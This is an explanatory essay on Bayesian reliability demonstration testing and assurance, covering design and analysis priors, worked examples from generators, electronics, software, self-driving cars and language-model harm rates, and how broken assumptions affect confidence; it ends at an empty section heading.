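Medical statisticians often separate the two tasks in the same way. Alhussain and Oakley (2020), in *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes*, use the experts' prior only to estimate the chance of success. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) calls the design prior the "sampling prior" and the analysis prior the "fitting prior". If a planner puts all of the sampling prior's probability on a failure rate exactly at the limit, the simulation gives the classical consumer's risk, so a regulator can check how often a Bayesian rule would pass a system that just misses the requirement.

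### The case for a single prior

In *On an Approach to Bayesian Sample Sizing in Clinical Trials*, Muirhead and Şoaita (2012) use the same prior to plan a trial and to judge its result. A trial succeeds if the posterior probability that the drug works reaches a threshold, and they use the same prior to calculate the chance of success. They call this approach "proper Bayesian" because it does not mix Bayesian and frequentist ideas. They mention proposals to use two priors but do not pursue them. According to Wilson and Farrow, Muirhead and colleagues argued for a single prior in a 2013 paper.

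The main reason to use the same prior for planning a test and judging its result is consistency. A prior is supposed to express everything known about the system. An engineer who relies on years of records to plan a test but ignores them when judging the result discards evidence, and may have to pay for extra trials to replace it. This argument is strongest when one organisation both pays for the test and decides whether to accept the system.

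A strong prior can bring a test close to passing before it begins. In one of Muirhead and Şoaita's examples, a drug trial succeeds if the probability that the drug works is at least 97.5% afterward. With a prior equivalent to data from two patients in each group, a trial of 60 patients has a 50% chance of success. With a prior that has the same average but is equivalent to data from 30 patients in each group, the chance is 78%. The stronger prior puts the probability that the drug works at 97.4% before the trial begins, 0.1 percentage points below the threshold.

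Plans based on posterior risks also use a single prior. In their 2008 chapter, Hamada and colleagues choose a plan that keeps the posterior consumer's and producer's risks low, and both risks depend on the prior as well as the test result. Hamada (2014), in *Bayesian binomial assurance tests for system reliability using component data*, applies these criteria to whole systems, using earlier component tests as the prior information. Wilson and Farrow object that this approach conflates the choice of sample size with the analysis of the results. They also find it somewhat artificial to have to specify one reliability level as acceptable and another as rejectable.

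The two sides partly disagree about what an analysis prior is for. If it expresses a person's beliefs, that person should not hold a different prior for planning. But an analysis prior can also set a standard of proof. A defence ministry may believe that a new radar is reliable and still demand enough evidence to convince a sceptic, because it has to justify the purchase to others.

### Turning engineers' knowledge into a design prior

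Few engineers could say what a and b should be in a beta distribution. Wilson and Farrow therefore describe the distribution by its average reliability and the number of trials this average is worth. An engineer might say that a generator should start 97.5% of the time, and that this estimate deserves as much weight as 200 trials. Both numbers can have their own distributions if the engineer is unsure of them.

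Lifetimes need more questions. Wilson and Farrow recommend asking about things that one could observe, such as the times by which one-third and two-thirds of a large group of units will have failed. If the Weibull distribution describes the lifetimes, the ratio of these times determines its shape parameter:

β = 0.997 / ln(time by which two-thirds fail / time by which one-third fail)

For times of 1,000 and 2,000 hours, β is about 1.4, so the failure rate rises as the units age. Engineers also state how uncertain they are about the ratio, which gives a distribution for β. They then answer questions about how much lifetimes vary between batches and how they change with stress. The questions refer to a large, imaginary group of units so that the answers reflect uncertainty about the product rather than chance variation in a small sample.

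Alhussain and Oakley give an example of turning such answers into a distribution. An expert thinks a treatment effect is equally likely to be above or below 0.40, and gives 0.25 and 0.55 as the lower and upper quartiles. The analyst fits a normal distribution to these three points. It implies a 5% chance that the effect is below 0.04 and a 5% chance that it is above 0.76. The analyst asks whether the expert agrees, and if not, they revise the distribution.

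A single smooth distribution sometimes fits an expert's answers but misrepresents their beliefs. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 70% chance that a treatment has some benefit and considers an effect of 0.5 most likely. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 matches both statements, but it also implies a 30% chance that the effect is greater than 1, twice the expert's best guess. Alhussain and Oakley would instead assign a 30% probability to no effect and use a narrower distribution for the remaining 70%. A developer who suspects a serious design fault could likewise give that fault its own probability.

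These discussions can be useful even before anyone calculates the assurance. Alhussain and Oakley report that the drug company GlaxoSmithKline has used assurance on a large scale and changed trial designs to deal with risks that came up while experts were stating their beliefs. But *Probability-informed testing for reliability assurance through Bayesian hypothesis methods* describes translating prior information into probabilities as often difficult.

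Engineers can then use records of similar products to refine their beliefs. Wilson and Farrow assume that each product, including the new one, has its own reliability drawn from a common distribution, rather than pooling the records as if they all came from one product. The records show both the average reliability and how much products differ. Because of this variation, even unlimited data on old products would leave some uncertainty about the new one.

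### Sceptical and mixture priors for the verdict

A sceptical analysis prior gives the system only a small chance of meeting the requirement. Wilson and Farrow suggest a 5% chance before the test and require at least 95% after it, so the test data must raise the odds from 1:19 to at least 19:1, a factor of at least 361.

Two priors can give a system the same 5% chance of meeting its requirement but require different amounts of testing to raise that chance to 95%. Suppose the requirement is fewer than 1 failure in 100 uses. A beta prior with a = 1 and b = 5.1 gives the system a 5% chance of meeting it, and 293 uses without a failure raise that chance to 95%. The uniform prior requires 298, slightly more, because the beta prior puts most of its remaining 95% on very high failure rates, which a test quickly rules out. Another sceptic might see a 5% chance that the system fails once in 1,000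 uses and a 95% chance that it just misses the requirement, and would need 651 uses without a failure.

A mixture prior is a weighted combination of several distributions. It can represent a buyer who is undecided between an optimistic and a pessimistic view. The test results update both the distributions and their weights, and the view that better predicted the results gains weight.

Wilson and Farrow also use a mixture when the developer does not know which prior the buyer will apply. Each possible prior leads to its own maximum number of failures, and the developer takes a weighted average of the resulting chances of passing. Suppose the developer with b = 499 plans 473 uses and thinks there is a 60% chance that the buyer will allow one failure and a 40% chance that the buyer will allow none. The assurance is 76% if one failure is allowed and 51% if none is, for an overall assurance of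 66%. Agreeing on the maximum before the test would remove this uncertainty.

### Emergency diesel generators

Wilson and Farrow compare three rules for the verdict, using the example of an emergency diesel generator for a nuclear power plant that has to start at least 96% of the time. The exact binomial test passes the generator if the result demonstrates this reliability at 95% confidence. The other two rules require a posterior probability of at least 95% that the generator is this reliable. One uses a sceptical prior, and the other uses a mixture of a favourable prior (60% weight) and a less favourable one (40%).

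The developer's first design prior has an average reliability of 97.5% and is worth about 200 trials. Wilson and Farrow then add the records of 63 generators at US plants, most of which failed on fewer than 3% of demands. The records change only the design prior:

| Rule for the verdict | Trials for 50% assurance, first design prior | Trials for 50% assurance, records added | Assurance of the longer test, records added |
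|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial test | 227 | 74 | 86.6% |
| Sceptical prior | 279 | 141 | 88.5% |
| Mixture prior | 222 | 78 | 87.2% |

For the exact test, the 227-trial plan allows four failures and the 74-trial plan allows none. No test shorter than 74 trials could demonstrate 96% reliability at 95% confidence. A generator that starts exactly 96% of the time would pass either test just under 5% of the time, so the records did not make the test easier for a bad generator. They did make the developer more confident that a good generator could pass the 74-trial test. Under the first design prior, that test would have had an assurance of roughly 30%.

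The first design prior also limits assurance to about 80%, because it leaves a 20% chance that the generator is less than 96% reliable. Most of that chance comes from uncertainty about the average reliability of such generators, which has a 17% chance of being below 96%. The records raise the average and greatly reduce the spread, so assurance can come close to 100%.

The comparison of the three rules is less certain than the effect of the records. Wilson and Farrow say the sceptical prior gives a 5% chance that the generator meets the target, and the two parts of the mixture give 75% and 25%, but the parameters printed in their preprint give about 3%, 93% and 47%. The required numbers of trials therefore illustrate the method better than they show which rule needs the shortest test.

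### When earlier data count towards the pass

In the generator example, the old records only helped the developer predict the verdict. In an assurance test as Meeker and Escobar define it, earlier data also count towards the verdict, which can reduce the number of new trials much further.

The zero-failure plans of Waller and Martz for nuclear components are an early example. The component passes if a test without failures raises the posterior probability that its failure rate is at or below a limit λ₁ to a chosen level γ. For a gamma prior with a = 1, the required test length in hours is

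T = −ln(1 − γ)/λ₁ − b

Each hour of the prior's weight b replaces one hour of testing. In Waller and Martz's main example, the limit is 2 failures per million hours and γ is 70%. Without the prior, the test would take about 602,000 hours, spread over many components. An engineer's beliefs replace about 600,000 of those hours, which leaves 1,987 hours to test. The assurance is 99.7%.

The prior alone gives a 69.9% probability that the component meets the requirement, and this test only has to raise it to 70%. Waller and Martz had rounded b down from 603,440 hours. With the unrounded figure, their formula would not have required a test. A component that failed at ten times the permitted rate would still pass the test 96% of the time.

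Grundler and colleagues, at the University of Stuttgart, work through a case in which a component has to show 95% reliability with 90% confidence. Two earlier tests are available. In one, ten specimens survived for longer than the required life, which is equivalent to about 28 specimens surviving for exactly that life. In the other, 12 specimens ran until they failed. Counting these data towards the verdict has the following effect on a test that allows no failures:

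| Earlier data that count | New specimens | Estimated chance of passing | Confidence from the new test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | under 50% | 90% |
| The ten survivors | 17 | 61–62% | 58% |
| Both tests | 1 | over 90% | 5% |

The formula that Grundler and colleagues use to combine the two earlier tests gives about a 95% probability, from those data alone, that the component meets the requirement, so the single specimen is not needed to reach 90%. They advise against testing only one specimen and prefer a plan with 16 specimens and one allowed failure, which has a 95% chance of success. A component that is exactly 95% reliable would pass that test 81% of the time, so nearly all of the evidence still comes from the earlier data.

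A recent example comes from the oil-services company Halliburton. In *Applying Bayesian Reliability Demonstration Testing to Downhole Electronics*, Shrivastava and Balasubramanian (2025) plan a test of an electronics module that has to work inside a well for 27 years at 125°C. Running the modules hotter simulates this life in about 15 months. The targets are reliabilities of 96.27%, 96.87% and 99.12%, each with 80% confidence. An ordinary test would need 42, 51 and 182 modules respectively, while a test that uses a prior based on four similar products needs 9, 16 and 130.

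The four products had estimated reliabilities of 99.53%, 99.26%, 96.44% and 92.80%. A beta prior distribution with the same mean and variance gives a 71% probability that the new module meets the lowest target, and testing nine modules without a failure raises this to 80%. The beta-binomial formula gives the nine-module test an assurance of 79%, compared with 45% for the 42-module test. Without the prior distribution, the nine-module test gives only 29% confidence.

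### An error in the prior counts twice

A favourable prior reduces the number of trials such a test needs and raises the predicted chance that the system will pass. For a requirement of fewer than 1 failure in 100 uses, a posterior probability of 95% and a beta prior with a = 1, the new test requires n = 299 − b trials without a failure. Its assurance, the predicted chance of passing, is b/(b + n) = b/299. Each additional unit of b therefore removes one trial and adds a third of a percentage point to the assurance.

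If the prior is wrong, both results are wrong. The last column of this table gives the actual chance of passing for a poor system that fails once in 50 uses:

| Weight of the prior, b | New uses | Predicted chance of passing | Actual chance for the poor system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 298 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 199 | 33% | 2% |
| 200 | 99 | 67% | 14% |
| 290 | 9 | 97% | 83% |

With b = 290, the developer expects to pass and probably will, even if the system is poor. The pass seems to confirm the prior. After nine uses without a failure, the calculation gives a 95% probability that the system meets the requirement, but the prior alone already gave nearly that much.

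If the buyer keeps a separate analysis prior, the same mistake does less harm. A developer with b = 290 would calculate a 49% assurance for the buyer's 298-use test, which is far too high for a poor system. But the poor system would still fail that test more than 99% of the time, so the developer would lose the cost of a test and the buyer would avoid accepting the system.

### Checking, discounting and varying the prior

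One way to reduce the danger is to check that the earlier data apply. Shrivastava and Balasubramanian accept a previous product as prior evidence only if:

- its technology is similar to that of the new product, or the new product improves on it;
- the stresses in its test were at least as high as those planned now;
- the assumptions used to convert test time into service life are similar;
- the expected ways of failing are similar.

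They also warn analysts against "hopeful thinking" when choosing a prior. The criteria still leave room for it, because an improved design can introduce new faults. In Shrivastava and Balasubramanian's own field, designs moved over about a decade from circuit boards to much smaller hybrid circuits, and then to a single chip holding most of the components. Whether the latest module is similar to its predecessors is a matter of engineering judgement.

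Grundler and colleagues assume in their calculations that all earlier data apply in full, even if the new results contradict them. They mention several methods for deciding how far earlier data apply, but find none that is both comprehensive and objective.

Analysts who only partly trust the old data can give them less weight. Halving the prior weight of 200 in the example above increases the new test from 99 uses to 199. A developer who trusts the old data completely can still use their full weight in the forecast. Keeping b = 200 in the design prior gives an assurance of 200/399, or about 50%. The fraction is hard to choose because the old data cannot show how similar the new system is.

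A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with different priors. In the Halliburton example, leaving out the worst of the four earlier products would raise the prior probability of meeting the lowest target from 71% to 89%. No test would then be needed to reach 80%. The need to test nine modules for 15 months therefore depends on the decision to count that product as similar.

The analyst's choice of changes to the prior also matters. Waller and Martz's engineer put 5% of the probability on each side of a range of failure rates, which gave a 70% posterior probability after a pass that the component met the requirement. Waller and Martz calculated that this would have been 75% if the correct figure on each side had been 2.5%, and 66% if it had been 10%. Both changes keep the same range and shift the result by only a few percentage points. If instead the typical failure rate were ten times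 as high, so that b was 60,000 hours, the component would still have a 97% chance of passing, but a pass would leave only a 12% probability that it met the requirement.

Changing only the design prior is less risky. In a medical example from *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance*, the required number of patients fell as the expected treatment effect rose, and grew as uncertainty about the effect increased. A poor design prior could therefore make the trial too small or too large, but the separate analysis prior would still determine what counts as success.

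### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors of safety-critical software have developed a stricter method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as the probability that the failure rate is below a certain value. Many priors fit these beliefs, so the assessor uses the one that gives the least support to the claim about the system and reports the result from that prior. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes this prior as encoding the most conservative beliefs consistent with what the assessor stated.

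Suppose an assessor is 50% sure that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses and says nothing else. The requirement is again fewer than 1 failure in 100 uses. To find the worst prior for a test without failures, the assessor places each part of the probability where it does most damage:

1. The 50% for very good systems goes to a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000, because better systems would be more likely to pass.
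2. The other 50% goes just above 1 in 100. A lower value would meet the requirement, and a test would rule out a much higher one more easily.

With this prior, the system needs 326 uses without a failure to reach a posterior probability of 95%. An assessor who began 80% sure would need 173 uses, and one who began 10% sure would need 569. The buyer who received many systems that narrowly missed the requirement was in this worst case.

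If the assessor states only the probability that the system meets the requirement, the worst prior consistent with that belief puts the good systems exactly at the limit and the bad ones just beyond it. A test can hardly distinguish between them, so no number of uses without a failure would raise the guaranteed probability.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the exact shape of a prior can matter. In their example, the claim to be supported is that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly with a probability of about 99%. With a uniform prior, supporting this claim takes 4,602 demands without a failure. They then keep only three facts about the uniform prior: how much probability it puts below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The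 worst prior consistent with these facts requires 46,861 demands, about ten times as many. It puts 99.99% of its probability on a single failure probability of about 1 in 4,200. Software with that failure probability can survive a fairly long test even though it falls slightly short of the claim.

Salako and Muhammad explain that the worst prior represents a cautious reading of the evidence, while the assessor's actual beliefs are the few stated probabilities. The worst prior limits the failure probability to a few exact values, but the assessor doesn't have to believe in that limit. Salako and Muhammad also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim and test result, so an assessor who wants to make another claim, or who sees a failure, has to find the worst prior again.

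If the assessor stated only the 50% belief, a single failure would reduce the guaranteed probability to zero, however many successes there were. The assessor would have to consider a prior in which every system with a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 is perfect, and the failure would rule out all of those systems. Salako and Muhammad find that the same can happen to predictions of future success. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect, and has to divide the possible failure probabilities into at least three ranges.

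Conservative inference still depends on prior beliefs, although it needs fewer of them. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that assessors must justify the stated probabilities, and that these probabilities strongly influence the result when the required reliability is extremely high. The usual calculation also assumes that failures occur independently, and even small departures from this assumption can significantly affect the result.

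The method is meant for reaching the verdict, so the developer still needs a design prior for predicting whether the system will pass. If that prior has b = 499, the chance of completing the 326 uses without a failure is 60%. If the assessor had begun only 10% sure and so required 569 uses, the chance would be 47%.

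## Software and AI systems: rare failures, related trials and new versions

Demonstrating a failure rate below 1 in 100 uses takes a few hundred trials. Some software has to meet limits that are millions of times stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil aircraft and one per trillion hours for a processor on urban trains. The aircraft limit is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying. But demonstrating that limit at 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

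Engineers can shorten tests of physical products by raising the stress, as in the tests of pressure vessels and downhole electronics. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this rarely works for software. Software fails when specific, often obscure combinations of events trigger design faults, and testers usually have no stress they can raise to make that happen sooner.

### Predicting the next clean run from the last one

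Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure, and an assessor has no other knowledge of it. Littlewood and Strigini represent this ignorance with a prior that is flat over all failure rates. The chance that the program will run for another t hours without a failure is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the further operating time t equals the failure-free time already observed, t₀, the chance of no failure during t is one half. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure must therefore have already observed a billion failure-free hours.

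The same argument works for separate trials. After m trials without a failure, a uniform prior becomes a beta distribution with a = 1 and b = m + 1, so the earlier formula b/(b + n) becomes

(m + 1) / (m + n + 1)

If a developer's only evidence is m earlier successes, the assurance of a zero-failure test with n trials is about one half when n equals m. For 90% assurance, m + 1 must be 9n, so the developer needs about nine times as many earlier successes as the new test has trials.

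Littlewood and Strigini use the case n = 1 to assess development methods. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all ten previous uses, the chance that it will do so the next time is 11/12. A 1 in 12 chance of a bad product is far too high for an aircraft, and few methods have even ten documented successes at this level of reliability.

A stronger prior helps only if the assessor already believes most of the conclusion. In another of their examples, an assessor wants a 50% chance that a program will run for a million hours without a failure, but can test it for only 1,000. One gamma prior that gives this result has a = 0.11 and b = 837. Before the test, it gives the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The program has a 92% chance of passing the 1,000-hour test, which is the test's assurance, but a pass raises the 46% to only 50%.

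### Automated driving

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show a lower rate at 95% confidence, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

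A fleet only slightly safer than human drivers would very likely fail this test. By the (1 − C)ʳ rule, a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would pass with probability 0.05^0.8, or 9%. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time. A developer with a uniform prior and 275 million clean miles would have only an even chance of driving another 275 million clean miles. For 90% assurance of doing so, the developer would first need about 2.5 billion clean miles.

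Kalra and Paddock also considered longer tests that a fleet can pass even if some deaths occur. A fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would have a 50% chance of showing that it is safer in about 5 billion miles and an 80% chance in about 11 billion. Driving 11 billion miles would take their 100 cars 518 years. Both percentages are probabilities of passing the test, calculated for that one assumed death rate.

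By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly the 275 million that the zero-failure test requires. The mileage alone does not show that its cars have nearly passed, because Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. Waymo also considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of death rates. At the 2013 rate, human driving would result in about three deaths over this distance. A single death, regardless of fault, would fail the zero-failure test, and a plan that allowed one death would require about 435 million miles.

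The evidence on more common crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. If the human rate were known exactly, Waymo's cars could have had about 45 such crashes over this distance and still shown, at 95% confidence, a lower rate than human drivers. For less serious crashes, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles.

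Waymo says it evaluates a type of crash once a power analysis indicates that it has enough miles to detect a difference. The power analysis is also a forecast based on an assumed crash rate.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) object that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car before it goes on the road. They use conservative Bayesian inference to add evidence from simulation and from checks of simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. If an assessor is 90% sure beforehand that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, about 69 million miles without a death would guarantee at least a 95% probability that it is safer than human drivers. But a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of driving that far without a death, so the 95% depends mainly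 on the assessor's initial 90%.

### A language model and 1 harmful answer in 10,000

Suppose a developer claims that a language model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes 29,956 requests without a harmful answer.

The claim is modest for a widely used model, since a model exactly at the limit would give 100,000 harmful answers per billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that deployed models answer billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands. A set of 1,000 clean answers provides less than 10% confidence that a model is within the limit. With a uniform prior, it gives the model only a 3% chance of passing the full test. The developer would need about 270,000 clean answers for 90% assurance.

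Another trial costs much less for a language model than for a car. A developer who can afford about 170,000 requests can allow up to ten harmful answers at the same confidence level, so the model needs a much smaller margin below the maximum failure rate to pass.

Jones and colleagues try to learn more from each request than whether a single answer is harmful. They estimate the request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model will give a harmful answer to it. They do this by asking the model for many answers to the same request, or by calculating how likely the model is to give a particular harmful answer. A request that the model refused once may still have an elicitation probability of, say, 1 in 1,000.

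Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. The forecast therefore concentrates on them:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test request, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line through the ten points, and extend it to rarer and more dangerous requests than any in the test.
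4. Draw elicitation probabilities for a large deployment from the measured values and the extended line, and calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer.

From 1,000 test requests, they forecast this chance for deployments of up to 500,000. The average error was 1.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 20. If they forecast a 1% chance of a harmful answer, the true chance could easily be 20%. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 300. These tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence about each dangerous substance, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

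Subtracting the forecast from 1 gives the chance that the answers will contain no failures, which is also the chance of passing a zero-failure test of that length. Jones and colleagues do not present it this way. They leave uncertainty estimates for future work, so the result is a single best guess that does not average over the possible positions of the line. Their forecasts do not include assurance, and neither do Waymo's power analyses or Kalra and Paddock's calculations.

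### What happens when the assumptions fail

The figure of 29,956 requests is based on the assumptions that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, that the grader makes no mistakes and that the model does not change. The table shows how violations of these assumptions affect the test. Actual confidence is 1 minus the probability that a model with a failure rate exactly at the limit passes. Assurance is calculated for a developer whose design prior is equivalent to 49,999 requests without a failure.

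| Departure from the assumptions | Actual confidence | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 63% |
| Harmful answers come in runs of two on average | 78% | 77% |
| About 300 prompts, each answered 100 times (worst case) | 3% | 99% |
| Harmful answers half as common in the test as in use | 78% | 77% |
| Grader misses a fifth of harmful answers | 91% | 68% |
| Grader flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 | over 99% | 3% |
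| 20,000 of the clean answers came from an older, unrelated version | 63% | 83% |

Most of these problems make the test easier to pass, which raises assurance and lowers confidence, so a developer who looked only at the chance of passing would see them as advantages.

### Related trials

Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs that cause failures often resemble each other and arrive together. A failure can corrupt the program's internal state and make another more likely. A self-driving car may make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change.

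They use a model in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous trial failed. Let d be the probability that one failure directly follows another. If failures are rare,

chance of n clean trials ≈ exp[−np(1 − d)]

Failures then come in runs that average 1/(1 − d) trials, and a test is clean as long as no run starts during it. If d is one half, 29,956 trials provide about as much evidence as 15,000 independent ones, so the developer needs twice as many for 95% confidence. Clustering changes predictions from past experience much less, because it reduces the evidence from the old trials and the difficulty of passing the new ones by the same factor. A long series of trials without failure therefore still has about an even chance of being followed by another of the same length.

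Related prompts can weaken a test more. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 always leads to a harmful answer and the others never do. Asking 300 prompts 100 times each gives 30,000 answers, but only 300 chances to find a bad prompt. A model exactly at the limit would pass 97% of the time. Real prompts are less extreme, since many have a small probability of eliciting a harmful answer, but testing new prompts still provides more information than repeating old ones.

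When assessors do not know how strongly trials are related, more clean results can even make them less confident. Salako and Zhao found that this eventually happens if an assessor starts testing without enough confidence in the system. A simplified example shows why. An assessor is 90% sure that a model gives 1 harmful answer in 100,000, independently of the others. There is a 9% chance that the rate is 1 in 10,000, also independently, and a 1% chance that it is 1 in 10,000 but in runs of about 1,000. The probability that the model meets the requirement changes as follows:

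| Clean answers so far | Probability that the model meets the requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 29,956 | 98% |
| 300,000 | 82% |
| 500,000 | 39% |

A good model would probably have given at least one harmful answer in 500,000 requests. The model with long runs of harmful answers starts a run only once in 10 million requests, so a test with no harmful answers is more likely with that model. A single isolated harmful answer would raise the probability that the model is good to more than 99.9%, because it is strong evidence against long runs. This agrees with another finding by Salako and Zhao, that a test with some failures can support more confidence than a test with none. They also found cases in which assuming independence does no harm.

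### Test inputs unlike real use

If harmful answers are half as common in the test as in real use, a model whose real rate is exactly at the permitted limit passes 22% of the time instead of 5%. Testers often write requests designed to provoke harmful answers, which puts the developer at a disadvantage by making such answers more common in the test than in real use. If these requests are ten times as likely as ordinary ones to produce a harmful answer, a model with a tenth of the permitted rate in real use has only a 5% chance of passing.

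Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program has no single reliability, because different users make different demands on it. They knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may change their requests in response to the model. A developer can sample from past traffic, but people may start using a more capable model for new purposes.

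For cars, the human benchmark also has to match the driving conditions. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 0.10 serious crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. A fleet driving in Phoenix would therefore seem almost four times safer if analysts compared it with San Francisco drivers instead of Phoenix drivers. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to the areas where its cars drive, but it cannot adjust for some other factors, such as the time of day. Its data also include little driving in snow, which is rare in its cities. The benchmark can also change over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

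### Errors by automated graders

Reading 29,956 answers would be tedious, so developers use software to judge them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and observe that cheap computing has made much longer tests possible. In such tests, doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the results matter more than the number of trials.

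A grader can miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones. If it misses a fifth of the harmful answers, the developer needs about 37,400 requests instead of 29,956 to keep 95% confidence. False alarms are a bigger problem for the developer, because if the grader flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfect model has only a 5% chance of passing.

People can correct false alarms easily because they only have to read the few flagged answers. Harmful answers that the grader missed are harder to find because they are among the thousands it approved. Developers can instead test the grader on answers they know to be harmful. If it catches 59 out of 59, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of harmful answers like these. It may still miss other kinds. In some experiments, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as useful to an attacker if it contained a particular word, such as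 "bleach" for chlorine gas. This rule would miss instructions that used another name for bleach and flag a warning never to mix bleach with vinegar.

Running a longer test does not reduce the risk that the grader is broken. If there is a 5% chance that a software error makes the grader approve everything, an unacceptable model has at least a 5% chance of passing at any test length.

### New versions

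Developers keep changing software, often in response to the failures they find. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. The only direct evidence that a repair worked is a long period without failures afterwards. Later repairs also improve reliability less, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose almost fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the total running time rose almost twelvefold.

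Earlier trials therefore count fully only if the update left the failure rate unchanged. If the developer gives this a probability w and otherwise starts again from a uniform prior, the assurance of a zero-failure test is

w · (m + 1)/(m + n + 1) + (1 − w) · 1/(n + 1)

With 270,000 earlier clean answers, the assurance of the 29,956-request test is 90% if nothing has changed. If w is 80%, assurance falls to 72%. Confidence stays at 95% as long as the new version has to pass the whole test by itself, but it falls if the developer counts old results toward the test.

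Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases when it compares crash rates, because dividing them would leave too few for each release. The result describes the whole service, with the most weight on recent miles. Waymo uses a separate process, based on its safety case, to decide whether a new release is ready. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's accident rate might stay nearly constant through updates if an unchanged safety subsystem prevents most accidents. For a major update, they treat the old and new rates as two related unknowns, so the assessor has to state how far the old evidence applies.

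Even a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week would need more than a year to drive 275 million miles with one software version. A language model developer can run 29,956 requests for every release, but if ten successive versions all have failure rates exactly at the limit and each takes a fresh test, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. If the developer trains each version on the requests that the last one failed and then reuses the same test requests, a pass is weak evidence of how the model will handle new ones.

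## Deciding whether to test, redesign or accept

A developer with a nearly finished system has to decide whether to put it through a demonstration test and how long the test should be. It may be better to improve the system first. After the test, the buyer has to decide whether to accept it. These decisions need different numbers:

| Decision | Numbers it needs |
|---|---|
| Run the test, and at what length? | Assurance, the cost of testing and the value of a pass |
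| Improve the system first? | Assurance, and the prior probability that the system meets the requirement |
| Accept the system? | The confidence level or posterior probability after the test, and the cost of each kind of error |

### Improving the system or lengthening the test

Assurance can be low because the system may be poor, or because the test is so short that even good systems often fail it. A developer can find out which by comparing assurance with q, the prior probability that the system meets the requirement. A longer test can raise assurance to about q but hardly any further.

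The developer who was 99.3% sure of meeting the requirement had only 63% assurance because of the test's design, and a longer test that allows some failures would help. The engineer who thought a system equally likely to be good or poor should improve the system or learn more about it before the demonstration test, because no test at 95% confidence could give that engineer more than 52.5% assurance.

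Before paying for a redesign, a developer should check whether existing records could resolve the doubt. In Wilson and Farrow's generator example, using records of similar generators raised the assurance of the same test from 50% to 87% without any change to the generator.

Sometimes a redesign and a longer test both help. For a developer who is 80% sure that a system is good, the 299-use test has an assurance of 59%. Assurance would rise to 67% with a redesign that made the developer 90% sure, to 78% with the 628-use test, and to 88% with both. A bigger reliability margin would also help, although Schmieder objects to paying for reliability needed only for the test.

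### Why a likely pass is not a reason to accept

Developers calculate assurance from the design prior and the test plan, before there are any test results. A high figure means that whoever chose the prior expects the system to pass, so it gives the buyer no information about the system beyond that person's existing beliefs.

Suppose two developers submit systems for the 299-use test. One calculates an assurance of 90% and the other 30%, and both systems complete the test without a failure. The buyer has the same test evidence about each system. If the first developer's forecast is based on 2,700 earlier uses without a failure, the buyer may reasonably want to count those uses as evidence too. But counting the 90% as well would count the same information twice.

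High assurance can also mean that a test is too easy. Temple and Robertson (2021), in *Conditional assurance*, warn that a drug trial whose success criterion is easy to meet may have high assurance but questionable value.

### What a test is worth

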